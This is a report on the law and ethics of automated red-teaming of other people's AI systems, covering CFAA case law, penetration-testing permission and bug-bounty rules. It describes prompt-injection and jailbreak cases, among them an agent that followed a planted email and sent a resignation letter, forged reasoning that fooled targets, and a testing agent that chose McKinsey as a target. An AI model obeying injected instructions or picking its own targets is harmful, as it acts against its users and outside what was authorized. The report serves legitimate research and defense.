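# Permission to Attack: The Law and Ethics of Automated Red-Teaming on AI Systems Owned by Others

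## What automated testing does to someone else's AI system

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. In computer security, which used the term earlier, a red team is authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization. AI researchers use the term more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outsiders' testing of released AI systems, with or without the owner's explicit consent.

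In automated red-teaming, a program, often itself an AI model, generates hostile inputs, sends them to the target and scores the responses. The target is usually a large language model (the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or an agent (a system that uses such a model to take actions like reading email or running code). AI companies routinely run these programs against their own models. Researchers and commercial testing services also run them against models, products and agents that belong to someone else, and they need to know whether they are allowed to.

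Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer's rules forbid, for instance by presenting a request for bomb-making instructions as fiction. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that override the ones an AI system already has. It is direct if the user types it in, and indirect if the attacker hides it in material the system will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an indirect injection that the company's own attack software found. The software planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

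The term "prompt injection" has no settled meaning. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), the law professor Ido Kilovaty uses it for any prompt engineered to get around content restrictions, which includes most jailbreaks.

### The testing loop

A test begins with a goal, say, getting a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address. Four steps then repeat until an attack works or the budget runs out:

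1. A generator writes an attack.
2. The target receives it and answers or, if it is an agent, acts.
3. A judge scores the result against the goal.
4. The score goes back to the generator, often with the target's full answer, and guides the next attempt.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) uses three separate models as attacker, victim and judge, and the attacker learns to produce manipulation and hate-speech attacks in Turkish and English. The judge can also be ordinary code. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in attacking agents and mostly used two judges together. One was code that checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and the other scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user.

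A poor judge ruins the exercise, because the generator drifts toward whatever scores well. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues built an attack model at OpenAI, which they describe in *GPT-Red* (2026). To guard against this drift, they gave no reward for attacks that altered parts of the scenario a real attacker could not reach. They also threw out jailbreaks in which the attacker supplied the forbidden text and only asked for a translation.

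The generator can use the feedback within one session, editing a failed attack and trying again. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker revising in sequence succeeded more often than one making the same number of independent attempts. Feedback can also train the generator itself. Early in its training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore all previous instructions. Later it forged passages in the style of the target's written reasoning, and targets treated these as their own reasoning and acted on them. OpenAI's announcement of the system, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that such forgeries succeeded more than 95% of the time against the older GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to resist GPT-Red's attacks.

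### Volume and speed

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared automated and manual attacks on Crucible, a practice site that hosts language models for anyone to attack, using records from February 2024 to March 2025. Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts and automated sessions 472.5, about 59 times as many. The researchers treated more than 40 queries within a minute as a sign of automation. At 40 attempts a minute, the average automated session would last about 12 minutes, while a person typing one attempt a minute would need nearly eight hours for the same number. The most active user made 37,698 attempts.

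Volume matters because most attacks fail. Only about one attempt in fifty succeeded on Crucible, yet users who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. In one challenge, a chatbot connected to a database had been instructed to keep one table secret. An automated session failed 613 times, and few people would have kept going that long. The 614th attempt requested a "valid and safe, permitted query" and misspelled the table's name, and the chatbot refused the request but printed the table's contents in the same reply.

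Skill may explain some of the gap, since people who can script an attack are probably better attackers. Successful manual attacks also tended to be fast, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones. Newer attack models have still widened the gap. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had found working attacks in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of the agent competition, where human attackers had managed 13%. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

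Automated testing affects the target's owner more when it runs on the live system than when it runs on a simulation. OpenAI tried GPT-Red on a vending machine in its own office, which was managed by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before it attacked the live agent, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. An outsider seldom has a simulation to practise on. Without one, every failed attempt also reaches the live system, where it uses computing capacity and may affect the orders or records of people who know nothing of the test. The volume of testing can itself break the owner's rules. In its rules for security testing, Microsoft encourages attempts to get past an AI system's restrictions from within the tester's own account, but forbids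 automated testing that generates excessive traffic.

### Who has a say over one target

"The owner" is often several parties. With the shop's chatbot, the developer built the underlying model, and the deployer, here the shop, runs a product on top of it. A cloud host supplies the computers. Connected services, such as a payment firm or an email provider, carry out the actions it triggers. Users are also involved, because the system stores their messages and purchases.

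These parties can want different things. Microsoft offers models on its cloud platform that it has not evaluated, including some from Anthropic and other developers, and tells customers to run their own safety evaluations. By contrast, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not support any security or penetration testing by customers on its Connect Customer service because of the risk of damage. A deployer's consent alone is therefore not enough to permit testing on that service. Connected services add more parties. When OpenAI (2026) invited outsiders to report safety problems in its products, it required anyone testing the links between its agents and outside tools to comply with the tool companies' terms.

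Automated testing may harm a system's users the most, though they have the least say in it. In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall, on its own initiative, used an autonomous agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent gained full read and write access to the live database within two hours, through a well-known type of flaw that is not specific to AI. The database held 57,000 user accounts and 46.5 million chat messages, in which staff had discussed strategy, mergers and client work. Nobody had asked the staff for permission. CodeWall says that it looked only at what it needed to confirm the problem, and that McKinsey fixed the flaw the day after receiving the report. It also says that its agent had suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the consultancy's public policy on reporting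 flaws. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* nonetheless lists the episode as reported "unauthorized access".

### Four kinds of rule

Criminal law punishes unauthorized access to a computer, in the United States mainly through the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A provider's terms of service also bind anyone who accepts them, and Longpre and colleagues found that the leading AI companies' terms forbade jailbreaks and allowed the company to close accounts or take legal action. Copyright law may apply because the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Data protection law becomes relevant when a test exposes personal information. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programs for other organizations, warns that some privacy laws don't make clear when a tester's access counts as a data breach that must be reported.

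### Testing for security and testing for safety

How much protection these rules give a tester often depends on what the test is looking for. Security testing looks for ways to make a system leak data or to do things in it without permission. Safety testing looks for harmful or biased outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon or worse answers for one ethnic group than for another. The same loop can run both kinds of test if the judge is given a different question.

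Microsoft and OpenAI both treat security flaws separately from other safety problems. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without the victim clicking anything. It lists hate speech, self-harm and unfair treatment separately, and decides only whether reports about them are in scope, without rating their severity. OpenAI has one reward program for security flaws and, since March 2026, another for safety. The safety program excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons. The program does accept prompt injections that hijack someone's agent and leak their data, if they work at least half the time.

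The distinction matters legally because many protections for researchers were developed for security alone. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that company safe harbors, promises not to pursue researchers who follow certain rules, mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. OpenAI widened its own promise to include some research on model safety after reading a draft of their paper. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, has also complained that some companies reward security findings while few give safety research any concrete protection. The gap has narrowed since HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbor for AI research in January, but an organization that joins HackerOne gets the security version by default and has to switch the AI version on. A researcher measuring racial bias can therefore have less protection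 than one looking for a data leak, even if both use the same software on the same target.

### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases, all of them close to things that people already do, differ in who gave permission and whose computer receives the attack.

In the jailbreak loop, a researcher with a paid account sends thousands of jailbreak attempts to a public chatbot over a weekend to measure how often it gives out dangerous instructions. The researcher plans to report the results to the developer. The account is genuine, no one else's data is involved, and the prompts enter the same way as every other customer's. But the terms of service forbid jailbreaking. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work.

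The vendor scan starts with a contract in which an insurer hires a testing company to attack the insurer's customer-service chatbot, which runs on another firm's model in a third firm's cloud. Such work is ordinary, and Microsoft (2025) offers deployers an automated red-teaming product with more than 20 attack strategies. For tests on its Azure cloud, Microsoft requires hired testers to have explicit written authorization from the owner of the resource, and it does not grant that authorization on the customer's behalf. The insurer has signed, but the attacks also reach the underlying model, whose developer has signed nothing.

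In a planted-page test, a researcher publishes a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents and counts how many agents comply. The instructions ask for something trivial, such as a visit to a second address. The agents come to the page, so the researcher never logs in to anyone's system. Dziemian and colleagues studied the same weakness in artificial settings, with the AI companies' cooperation. Their 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. On the open web, the agents belong to strangers who have not agreed to the test, and the researcher cannot know beforehand whose agent will visit or what it has access to.

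A researcher who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run the loop without using anyone else's computer. There is no account for a provider to close, and no other user's data is within reach. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason why so much research used Meta's Llama models, although those came with a license and Meta reserved the right to withdraw access. Attacks found on a local copy may also work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that succeeded against several families of models. They published 95 attacks on Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after checking that none of them worked on any closed model. They gave the full collection to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

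## Written permission: how penetration testers obtain it and where it fails

In penetration testing, an organization pays specialists to break into its computers, and sometimes its buildings, and report how they did it. Permission separates this work from crime. GovRAMP's *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2020), which covers tests of technology companies that serve American state governments, defines a penetration test as a "proactive and authorized exercise". Testers get permission in writing, through a routine that predates chatbots. The routine works well when one organization owns everything under attack, but AI systems usually have several owners.

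### From first contact to final report

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, describes the routine for obtaining written permission. The guide is voluntary outside the federal government. GSA, the government's purchasing agency, still lists it beside much newer standards in a contract template, *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*.

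The client and the testing company first agree on the purpose of the test and sign a contract. Scarfone and colleagues recommend always involving lawyers in intrusive tests. The lawyers may limit what each side owes if something breaks, bind the testers to secrecy, and check whether the test could expose private data. Outside testers must confirm that someone with proper authority has granted permission, and should keep a signed copy of the plan.

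The central part of the plan is the scope, which lists the systems that the testers may attack by network address and preferably also by name. An exclusion list names the systems they must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. The scope also covers methods. For example, if the testers may crack passwords, the plan specifies how they will obtain the passwords. Scarfone and colleagues want prohibitions worded unambiguously.

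Many tests also have rules of engagement, which contain the same information as the plan but also authorize acts that the client's policies normally forbid, such as taking over a machine. They set the hours of testing and sometimes its pace. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, which the security firm Praetorian uses inside its clients' networks, allows one password attempt per account per hour, presumably to avoid locking staff out. A senior manager and the leader of the test team sign the rules. Testers who will enter buildings also carry a signed form with contact details to show to guards or police.

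Clients often don't tell their own security staff about a test, to see whether they notice the attack. The plan therefore has to specify who does know and how to keep an alarm from being reported to outside authorities. Testers log each command with its time, tool and source address. The client can use the log to tell the testers from a real intruder, and the testers can use it to defend themselves if someone blames them for an unrelated failure.

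The rules also state when testing must stop. If a test damages a system or the testers find a real intruder, Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the testers leave the affected systems alone until the client approves testing to resume.

The testers' notes would help an attacker, so the testers encrypt and later erase them. Some clients cut off outside testers' access to the data as soon as the final report arrives. That report lists the weaknesses and recommends repairs, but testers should report a critical weakness as soon as they find it. Automated tools raise many false alarms, so someone has to check their results. According to Scarfone and colleagues, checking by hand is usually more accurate than running a second tool, which may make the same mistakes.

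### Two arrests in Iowa

Written permission gives testers little protection if the person who signed it had no right to grant it. In 2019 Iowa's State Court Administration hired Coalfire, a Colorado firm, to test the security of its computers and court buildings. Coalfire had done a similar job for the Iowa judiciary three years earlier. Shortly after midnight on September 11, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, broke into the Dallas County courthouse. They spent nearly 24 hours in custody.

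The Associated Press (2019) reported that the $75,000 contract named the courthouse and provided for a "physical penetration test", although the state at first maintained that it had hired Coalfire only to test electronic access to court records. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the testers were allowed to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open or tamper with alarms. They found a courthouse door unlocked, closed it, then worked the latch with a plastic cutting board. When the alarm went off, they waited for the police and produced a letter listing state employees who could vouch for them.

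At first, the deputies reached some of the officials listed on the letter and seemed satisfied. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers recall that the officers told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived. He thought the cutting board was a tool for forcing the door and believed that the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One contact on the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission for physical break-ins.

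The initial charges were third-degree burglary, a felony that carries up to five years in prison, and possession of burglary tools. The two men went free on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass, a misdemeanor, and dropped them on January 30, 2020.

By then an outside law firm had investigated for the judiciary, and the Associated Press (2019) reported the firm's findings in October. The contract was ambiguous about after-hours entry, and the judiciary had supervised the testing poorly, but neither side had meant to deceive anyone. The investigators thought the greatest failing was that nobody had considered the counties, which provide security for their courthouses. The state judiciary appeared to have authority over security in the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether that authority extended to the rest of the building, which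 a tester has to cross to reach a courtroom.

Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company also had not known that the state owned some things and the county others. He said that when a client's chief security officer asks for a test of certain network addresses, testers typically treat that as enough, and that Coalfire was now asking when a lawyer should review such a request.

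The same team had met a state trooper while testing the Judicial Branch Building, a state-owned building in the capitol complex. By the testers' account, the trooper checked their authorization from the state and the test went on.

Iowa's chief justice responded by forbidding testers to break into courthouses or enter them after hours. The court administration's head of information technology had signed the Coalfire contract, but from then on a lawyer had to review every testing contract and the court administrator had to approve it personally, with input from sheriffs and others.

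DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and Leonard, and on January 21, 2026 they settled for $600,000. Under the terms their lawyer, Diaz (2026), gives in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, the defendants pay, and the testers drop the suit and release their claims. The two testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized, but these terms leave open whether the state judiciary could permit a break-in at a county courthouse.

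### Whose signature an AI test needs

The insurer's chatbot in the vendor scan has the same problem as the courthouse. The insurer can permit attacks only on what it controls: its instructions to the model, the documents the chatbot can search, and its customers' accounts. Its contract with the developer lets it use the model, but a right to use something does not ordinarily include a right to let others attack it.

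Scarfone and colleagues write that if part of a client's system sits on another company's network, that company must usually consent in writing too. They consider computers shared by several organizations a similar case. Commercial language models are generally shared in this way, with the same servers handling requests from many companies' customers.

Large providers publish standing rules, such as Microsoft's for Azure, rather than negotiate every test. These rules amount to advance consent, within limits. If a provider prohibits customer testing, as AWS does for Connect Customer, an insurer cannot authorize a scan, however carefully it words the contract. Permission from one provider also does not cover another provider's system.

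The developer's permission is probably the hardest to establish. Microsoft encourages customers to test other developers' models that it hosts, but a developer's terms may still forbid jailbreaks. An insurer may therefore have Microsoft's encouragement without the developer's consent.

If the testing company uses a commercial model to write the attacks or judge the answers, that model's provider becomes another party involved in the test. The provider has its own terms and receives whatever the chatbot reveals.

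### A sample authorization for the vendor scan

Suppose the chatbot can answer questions about insurance policies, look up claims and issue small refunds through a payment firm. The insurer and the testing company could sign an authorization like this one, in which the figures are illustrative.

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Signatories | The insurer's chief security officer and general counsel; the testing company's team leader |
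| Endpoint | The chat address of a private copy of the chatbot, with 20 test accounts and a dummy payment system. No testing of the public chatbot |
| Permitted attacks | Direct prompt injection; indirect injection through files in the test accounts; jailbreaks meant to reveal hidden instructions or another customer's data |
| Limits | 10 messages a minute, 10,000 messages in all and $500 in model charges, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. on three named nights |
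| Excluded tools and methods | Flooding the system, using stolen passwords, tricking staff, attacking the cloud host's own systems, seeking weapon-making instructions |
| Data | Invented customer records only. No transcripts to any AI service that this document does not list. Testers erase their copies 90 days after the final report |
| Logging | Time, account, full message, full answer and every action the chatbot attempts |
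| Stop signal | The insurer may cancel the test accounts' access key at any time. The software halts by itself if a real customer's record appears or if more than 2% of replies are errors. Only a signatory may approve a restart |
| Contacts | Two people on call throughout testing hours, both of whom have read this document |

Testing on a private copy removes most of the danger. Scarfone and colleagues suggest using duplicates to reduce the risk to working systems, and here a duplicate also reduces the number of companies that must consent. The payment firm receives no requests, because the copy's refund function calls a dummy that records the attempt and pays nothing. The copy also contains no real customer records. The cloud host and the model developer must still consent, because the copy runs on the same cloud and sends its queries to the same model.

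A copy can differ from the live chatbot in important ways, so the insurer may later want the live one tested. That test would need a new authorization, with lower limits and the payment firm's signature.

The limit of 10,000 messages would cover about 21 automated sessions of the average length that Mulla and colleagues recorded on their practice site. The software would reach the limit in just over four hours at 40 messages a minute, or almost 17 hours at 10 a minute. The slower rate gives the cloud host less reason to complain of excessive traffic and the insurer more time to notice a problem. The spending cap is separate because developers usually charge by the amount of text, so an attack model that writes very long prompts can run up a large bill within the message limit.

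Automated software may send its next attack within seconds, so a phone call alone is too slow to stop it. Canceling the access key works even if a fault prevents the testing software from halting on command. The requirement that contacts have read the document is a response to the Iowa case, where one contact was unreachable and another disputed the letter.

Once this document is signed, the testing company has all the permission the insurer can give. It must still check that the cloud host's published rules allow this kind of test at this volume, and that the insurer's contract with the developer allows hostile testing. The host need not sign anything if its rules allow the test and don't require notice or approval. If the contract forbids jailbreaks or doesn't mention testing, the insurer should ask the developer in writing, and the testers should not attack the model until the developer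 answers. Meanwhile, they can test the insurer's own code, for instance by calling the claims lookup directly to see whether it gives one customer another's records.

The vendor scan is therefore permitted once the insurer has signed and both the host's rules and the developer's terms allow it. A testing company that goes ahead with only the insurer's signature is not much like a burglar, since a paying customer of the developer invited it in. But it takes the same risk Coalfire did, that its client may not have the authority to give permission.

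### Open permission

Researchers without a client can sometimes rely on permission that an owner offers to everyone through a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is an organization's published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws to it. A bug bounty adds a reward. The published text has to serve as contract, scope list and rules of engagement, and the researcher cannot negotiate it.

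Many organizations run these programs through HackerOne. Under its *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), anyone who submits a report agrees to the policy of the organization that receives it. Any resulting contract is between the tester and that organization. HackerOne is not a party to it and accepts no liability for mistakes in a policy that a tester relied on.

An open invitation, like an insurer's signature, cannot authorize testing on systems that someone else runs. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* treat research that follows the company's policy as authorized under the CFAA, but they exclude some addresses within GitHub.com because other companies run those sites. Software instructed to attack everything under GitHub.com would soon go out of scope. HackerOne notes that adopting one of its safe harbors does not change which systems a program opens to testing.

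Sometimes the flaw is in a component that a third party supplied. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* requires testers to make a good-faith effort to notify the component's owner before reporting the flaw elsewhere, unless the program's policy provides otherwise. With a chatbot, that owner may well be the model developer, but a tester often cannot tell from outside whether the flaw is in the model or the deployer's code.

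### What bounty programs allow automated testers to do

HackerOne says AI-driven reports began arriving in large numbers in February 2026. Its vice-president of operations, Lee (2026), writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the company received 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier. HackerOne now verifies the identity of anyone who submits to a paid program, and its own AI agents process close to half of all reports, mainly by closing spam, duplicates and other clear-cut cases. Some programs have also restricted who can report. After a rush of poor reports over the winter holidays, Node.js, a widely used open-source project, stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from newcomers without a track record (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026).

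HackerOne also updated its conduct rules between April and June. The current code encourages researchers to use AI tools, including to find flaws, and makes them responsible for whatever the tools do. "Hackbots" (AI testing agents) may not operate fully autonomously, and a human expert must investigate and confirm each finding before it goes to the organization. The wording concerns reports more than attacks, so an agent that tests overnight and leaves its findings for a person to check in the morning seems to comply. It would still have to follow the program's limits on automation, request volume and speed. Researchers need the program's explicit permission for excessive traffic, phishing and tests that affect a system's availability.

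HackerOne's penalties are harsher for bad reports than for dangerous tests. Someone who submits large numbers of poor or unchecked reports gets a final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent one. For unsafe testing, the penalties start with an educational notice and reach a permanent ban only at the sixth offense, although HackerOne may skip steps in serious cases. That order makes sense for a company with many reports to sort, but unsafe tests are the greater danger to users of a live AI system.

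Testing companies have further duties under HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), which took effect on May 11. They must identify themselves as commercial and tell HackerOne when they are acting for a client. They may not put confidential information, including details of a flaw, into another company's AI tools without permission. An ordinary red-teaming loop could easily break that rule if another company runs the judge model.

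The number of programs that accept automated testing is uncertain. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by pwnkit, which makes an AI attack tool, covers the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account in May. It classes 131 as banning automation, 198 as discouraging or limiting it, 259 as not mentioning it and only 2 as allowing it. These figures need confirmation because pwnkit has kept its data private and classified the policies by searching for terms such as "scanner" and "fuzz" near phrases such as "not allowed". A policy that bans one noisy kind of scanner could therefore be counted as a ban on all automation.

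pwnkit also makes HackerOne's rules sound stricter than they are. It describes commercial status as a category for organizations that run automation, but the terms apply that status to companies, people working on their behalf and people whom a third party pays. A lone researcher running an agent for bounties is not commercial, while a firm whose staff type every attack by hand is. pwnkit further asserts that silence about automation does not count as consent. The code has no such rule. A slow, supervised test of a system in scope therefore looks acceptable where the policy does not mention automation, though a flood of requests does not.

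Software may also have trouble determining the scope. By pwnkit's count, 23 of 292 paid programs had no usable list of targets in the data HackerOne supplies to automated tools, and described their scope only in the written policy. An agent that relied on the list would find nothing to test, and one that guessed could attack systems it had no permission to test. Under HackerOne's code, testers who are unsure whether a test is safe should ask the organization before running it.

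## What counts as unauthorized access under United States law

Testing without a signed contract or a bounty policy is not necessarily a crime. The CFAA (18 U.S.C. § 1030) punishes access "without authorization" but does not define authorization, so courts have had to define it. The leading cases concern a police database, social networks and job sites, and AI testers have to reason from those.

### The offences and the civil claim

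Section 1030(a)(2) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and by doing so obtains information from a "protected computer". A protected computer is in effect any computer connected to the internet, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce. The information need not be secret or valuable, and the tester need not intend any harm. The section exempts authorized law enforcement and intelligence work but not research.

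A first offence carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which could apply to a testing company or a bounty hunter. The five-year maximum also applies if the information was worth more than $5,000 or the access furthered another crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Attempts carry the same penalties, so an attack that the target blocks can still be an offence.

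Section 1030(a)(5) deals with damage, meaning any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Crashing a chatbot would count, and so would deleting a customer's record. The subsection contains three separate offences:

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind about the damage | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, information, code or command | Intends to cause damage without authorization | 1 year, or 10 if a listed harm follows |
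| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization | Reckless | 1 year, or 5 if a listed harm follows |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorization | None required, but the access must cause both damage and loss | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers. Penalties under (a)(5)(A) are higher still if someone is seriously injured or dies.

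The first of these offences does not require unauthorized access, so a paying customer who deliberately floods a chatbot until it fails can commit it. A customer whose scan accidentally crashes the service does not, because the customer was authorized to use it and meant no damage. If someone who knows they have no authorization to use the system accidentally causes the same crash, (a)(5)(C) can apply.

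Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue within two years, if the conduct involved one of five listed harms. For a company whose chatbot has been attacked, the most likely harm is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence and assessing the damage, so 50 hours of staff time on that work at $100 an hour would reach the threshold. The computer's owner is not the only one who can sue, so a cloud host or payment firm could do so as well as the deployer. A prosecutor does not need to show any loss to bring the basic charge under (a)(2).

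### Van Buren and the gate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, searched a law enforcement database for license plate information in exchange for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not.

The CFAA defines exceeding authorized access as using authorized access to get or change information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the case depended on the meaning of the word "so". The government took it to mean "in that particular manner or circumstance", which would let any employer's policy or website's terms set the limits of the crime. The majority took it to refer back to the use of a computer that the person may access. A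 person who may open Folder Y but not Folder X therefore commits an offence by taking information from Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a forbidden purpose.

The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of each area within it. The three dissenters compared computer access to entry onto land, where someone whom the owner admits for one purpose trespasses by using the entry for another. A developer might well make the same comparison about a customer who signs up to attack its model, but the majority rejected the dissenters' view.

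The Court declined in its eighth footnote to decide whether only technology can create a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the difference with an employee who plays solitaire at work. The game is not a CFAA violation if the employer's policy limits the computer to business use, but it might be if the policy forbids opening the games folder at all, even though the folder has no password. Under another possible reading, the test is mainly technical, but written rules help to interpret the technical barriers. For example, a password does little to restrict access if the owner shares it and a policy permits its use.

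A rule against jailbreaking in an AI company's terms of service looks like a limit on use, which *Van Buren* puts outside the CFAA. The company could try to reword it as a ban on accessing the service for testing. The digital-rights group EFF doubts this would easily work, because the Court rejected a similar government argument about rules for using a confidential database. EFF's reading seems better, but the footnote leaves room for a company to argue otherwise.

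### Public pages

hiQ Labs used automated software to collect public LinkedIn profiles, then sold employers analyses of their workers' skills and of who might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and tried to block its software. hiQ asked a court to order LinkedIn to let it continue. In the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld a temporary order in hiQ's favor.

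The court divided computers into three kinds: those open to everyone, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. Public LinkedIn profiles belonged to the first kind. Viewing them required no permission, so the idea of access "without authorization" did not apply. In the court's view, LinkedIn's ban on one particular visitor did not make public pages private. The court also relied on the law's history. The original 1984 law covered only computers that held national security or financial data or that the government used, none of which were open to the public. A House report from that year compared the crime to "breaking and entering".

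The ruling is limited because hiQ only had to raise "serious questions" about the law at that stage, and the court wrote only that access to public data was "likely" to be lawful under the CFAA. LinkedIn later won a consent judgment on other grounds, but the law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in August 2026 that the CFAA ruling was still binding in the Ninth Circuit.

A chatbot that anyone can use without logging in probably doesn't restrict access to the chatbot itself. The computers behind it may still have restricted areas, and whether a prompt can break into one is a separate question. Data that an owner has exposed by mistake is harder to classify. A House committee discussing a related law on stored messages wrote in 1986 that people may reasonably treat material as public if the means of reaching it are widely known and they meet no warnings, encryption or password requests. Data at an obscure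 address that only a scanner would find does not clearly meet that test.

### Access after a cease-and-desist letter

Power Ventures ran a website that brought together a user's contacts from several social networks. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who recruited 100 friends. When users agreed to share the offer, Power's software posted it through their Facebook accounts, and Facebook's system sent more than 60,000 emails. Facebook wrote to Power on December 1, demanding that it stop, and then blocked its IP address. Power switched addresses and continued until late January.

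In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), better known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the CFAA only when it continued to access Facebook after receiving Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Until then, the users' consent had at least arguably given Power permission. The court compared Power to someone whose friend lends them the key to a safe-deposit box. If that person arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun and the bank throws them out, the friend's permission does not entitle them to return. Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored it.

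In the vendor scan, an insurer's invitation may similarly give the testing company an arguable right to send prompts through the chatbot to the developer's model. Under the court's reasoning, that right would end once the developer told the testing company to stay out, and the company could not restore it by using a new address or getting a third party to help.

*Power Ventures* also protects testers in some ways. The court held that breaking a website's terms does not violate the CFAA "without more". Getting around an IP address block is not enough either, since a blocked user may not know about the block or may think that someone else sharing the address caused it. The court relied on a letter sent to Power and on later internal emails in which its executives discussed how to get around the block. The court left open what happens if a company's standard terms automatically cancel permission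 when a user breaks them.

Nobody disputed that Facebook's employees had spent more than $5,000 worth of time investigating and responding. The Supreme Court's later comments in *Van Buren* may make such claims harder, because the Court described the civil claim as covering "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and a harmless test may cause none. The founder of a testing company could also be personally liable. The Ninth Circuit held Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, personally liable because the campaign was his idea and he directed it.

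### Researchers who planned to break the rules

*Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in 2020 by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, is probably the closest case to AI testing. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. They planned to post fictitious jobs, create fictitious job seekers and compare the rankings. They would pay any fees and state in each posting that the job was not real, but false accounts would still break the sites' terms. They sued before starting, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

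The judge did not rule on the free-speech argument, because he concluded that the plan was not a crime under the CFAA. He held that access is unauthorized only if someone bypasses an "authentication gate", such as a password check to confirm that the user is the person with the right to enter. The researchers would not bypass one, because they would log in with the usernames and passwords they had created for their own test accounts.

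He gave several reasons for refusing to treat terms of service as gates. The terms are long, hard to follow and subject to change, so they give poor warning of what is criminal. Treating them as gates would also let each website write its own criminal law. Finally, courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor and prefer readings that avoid a constitutional problem.

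The decision is encouraging for anyone auditing an AI system for bias, but it does not bind other courts. No website had sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter, so the judge did not decide what effect one would have. He also did not decide whether the researchers could use false or borrowed business details to pass an identity check. During the case, the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible". The department did not publish a charging policy on good-faith research until 2022.

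### The test in five questions

Taken together, the cases suggest these questions for a tester:

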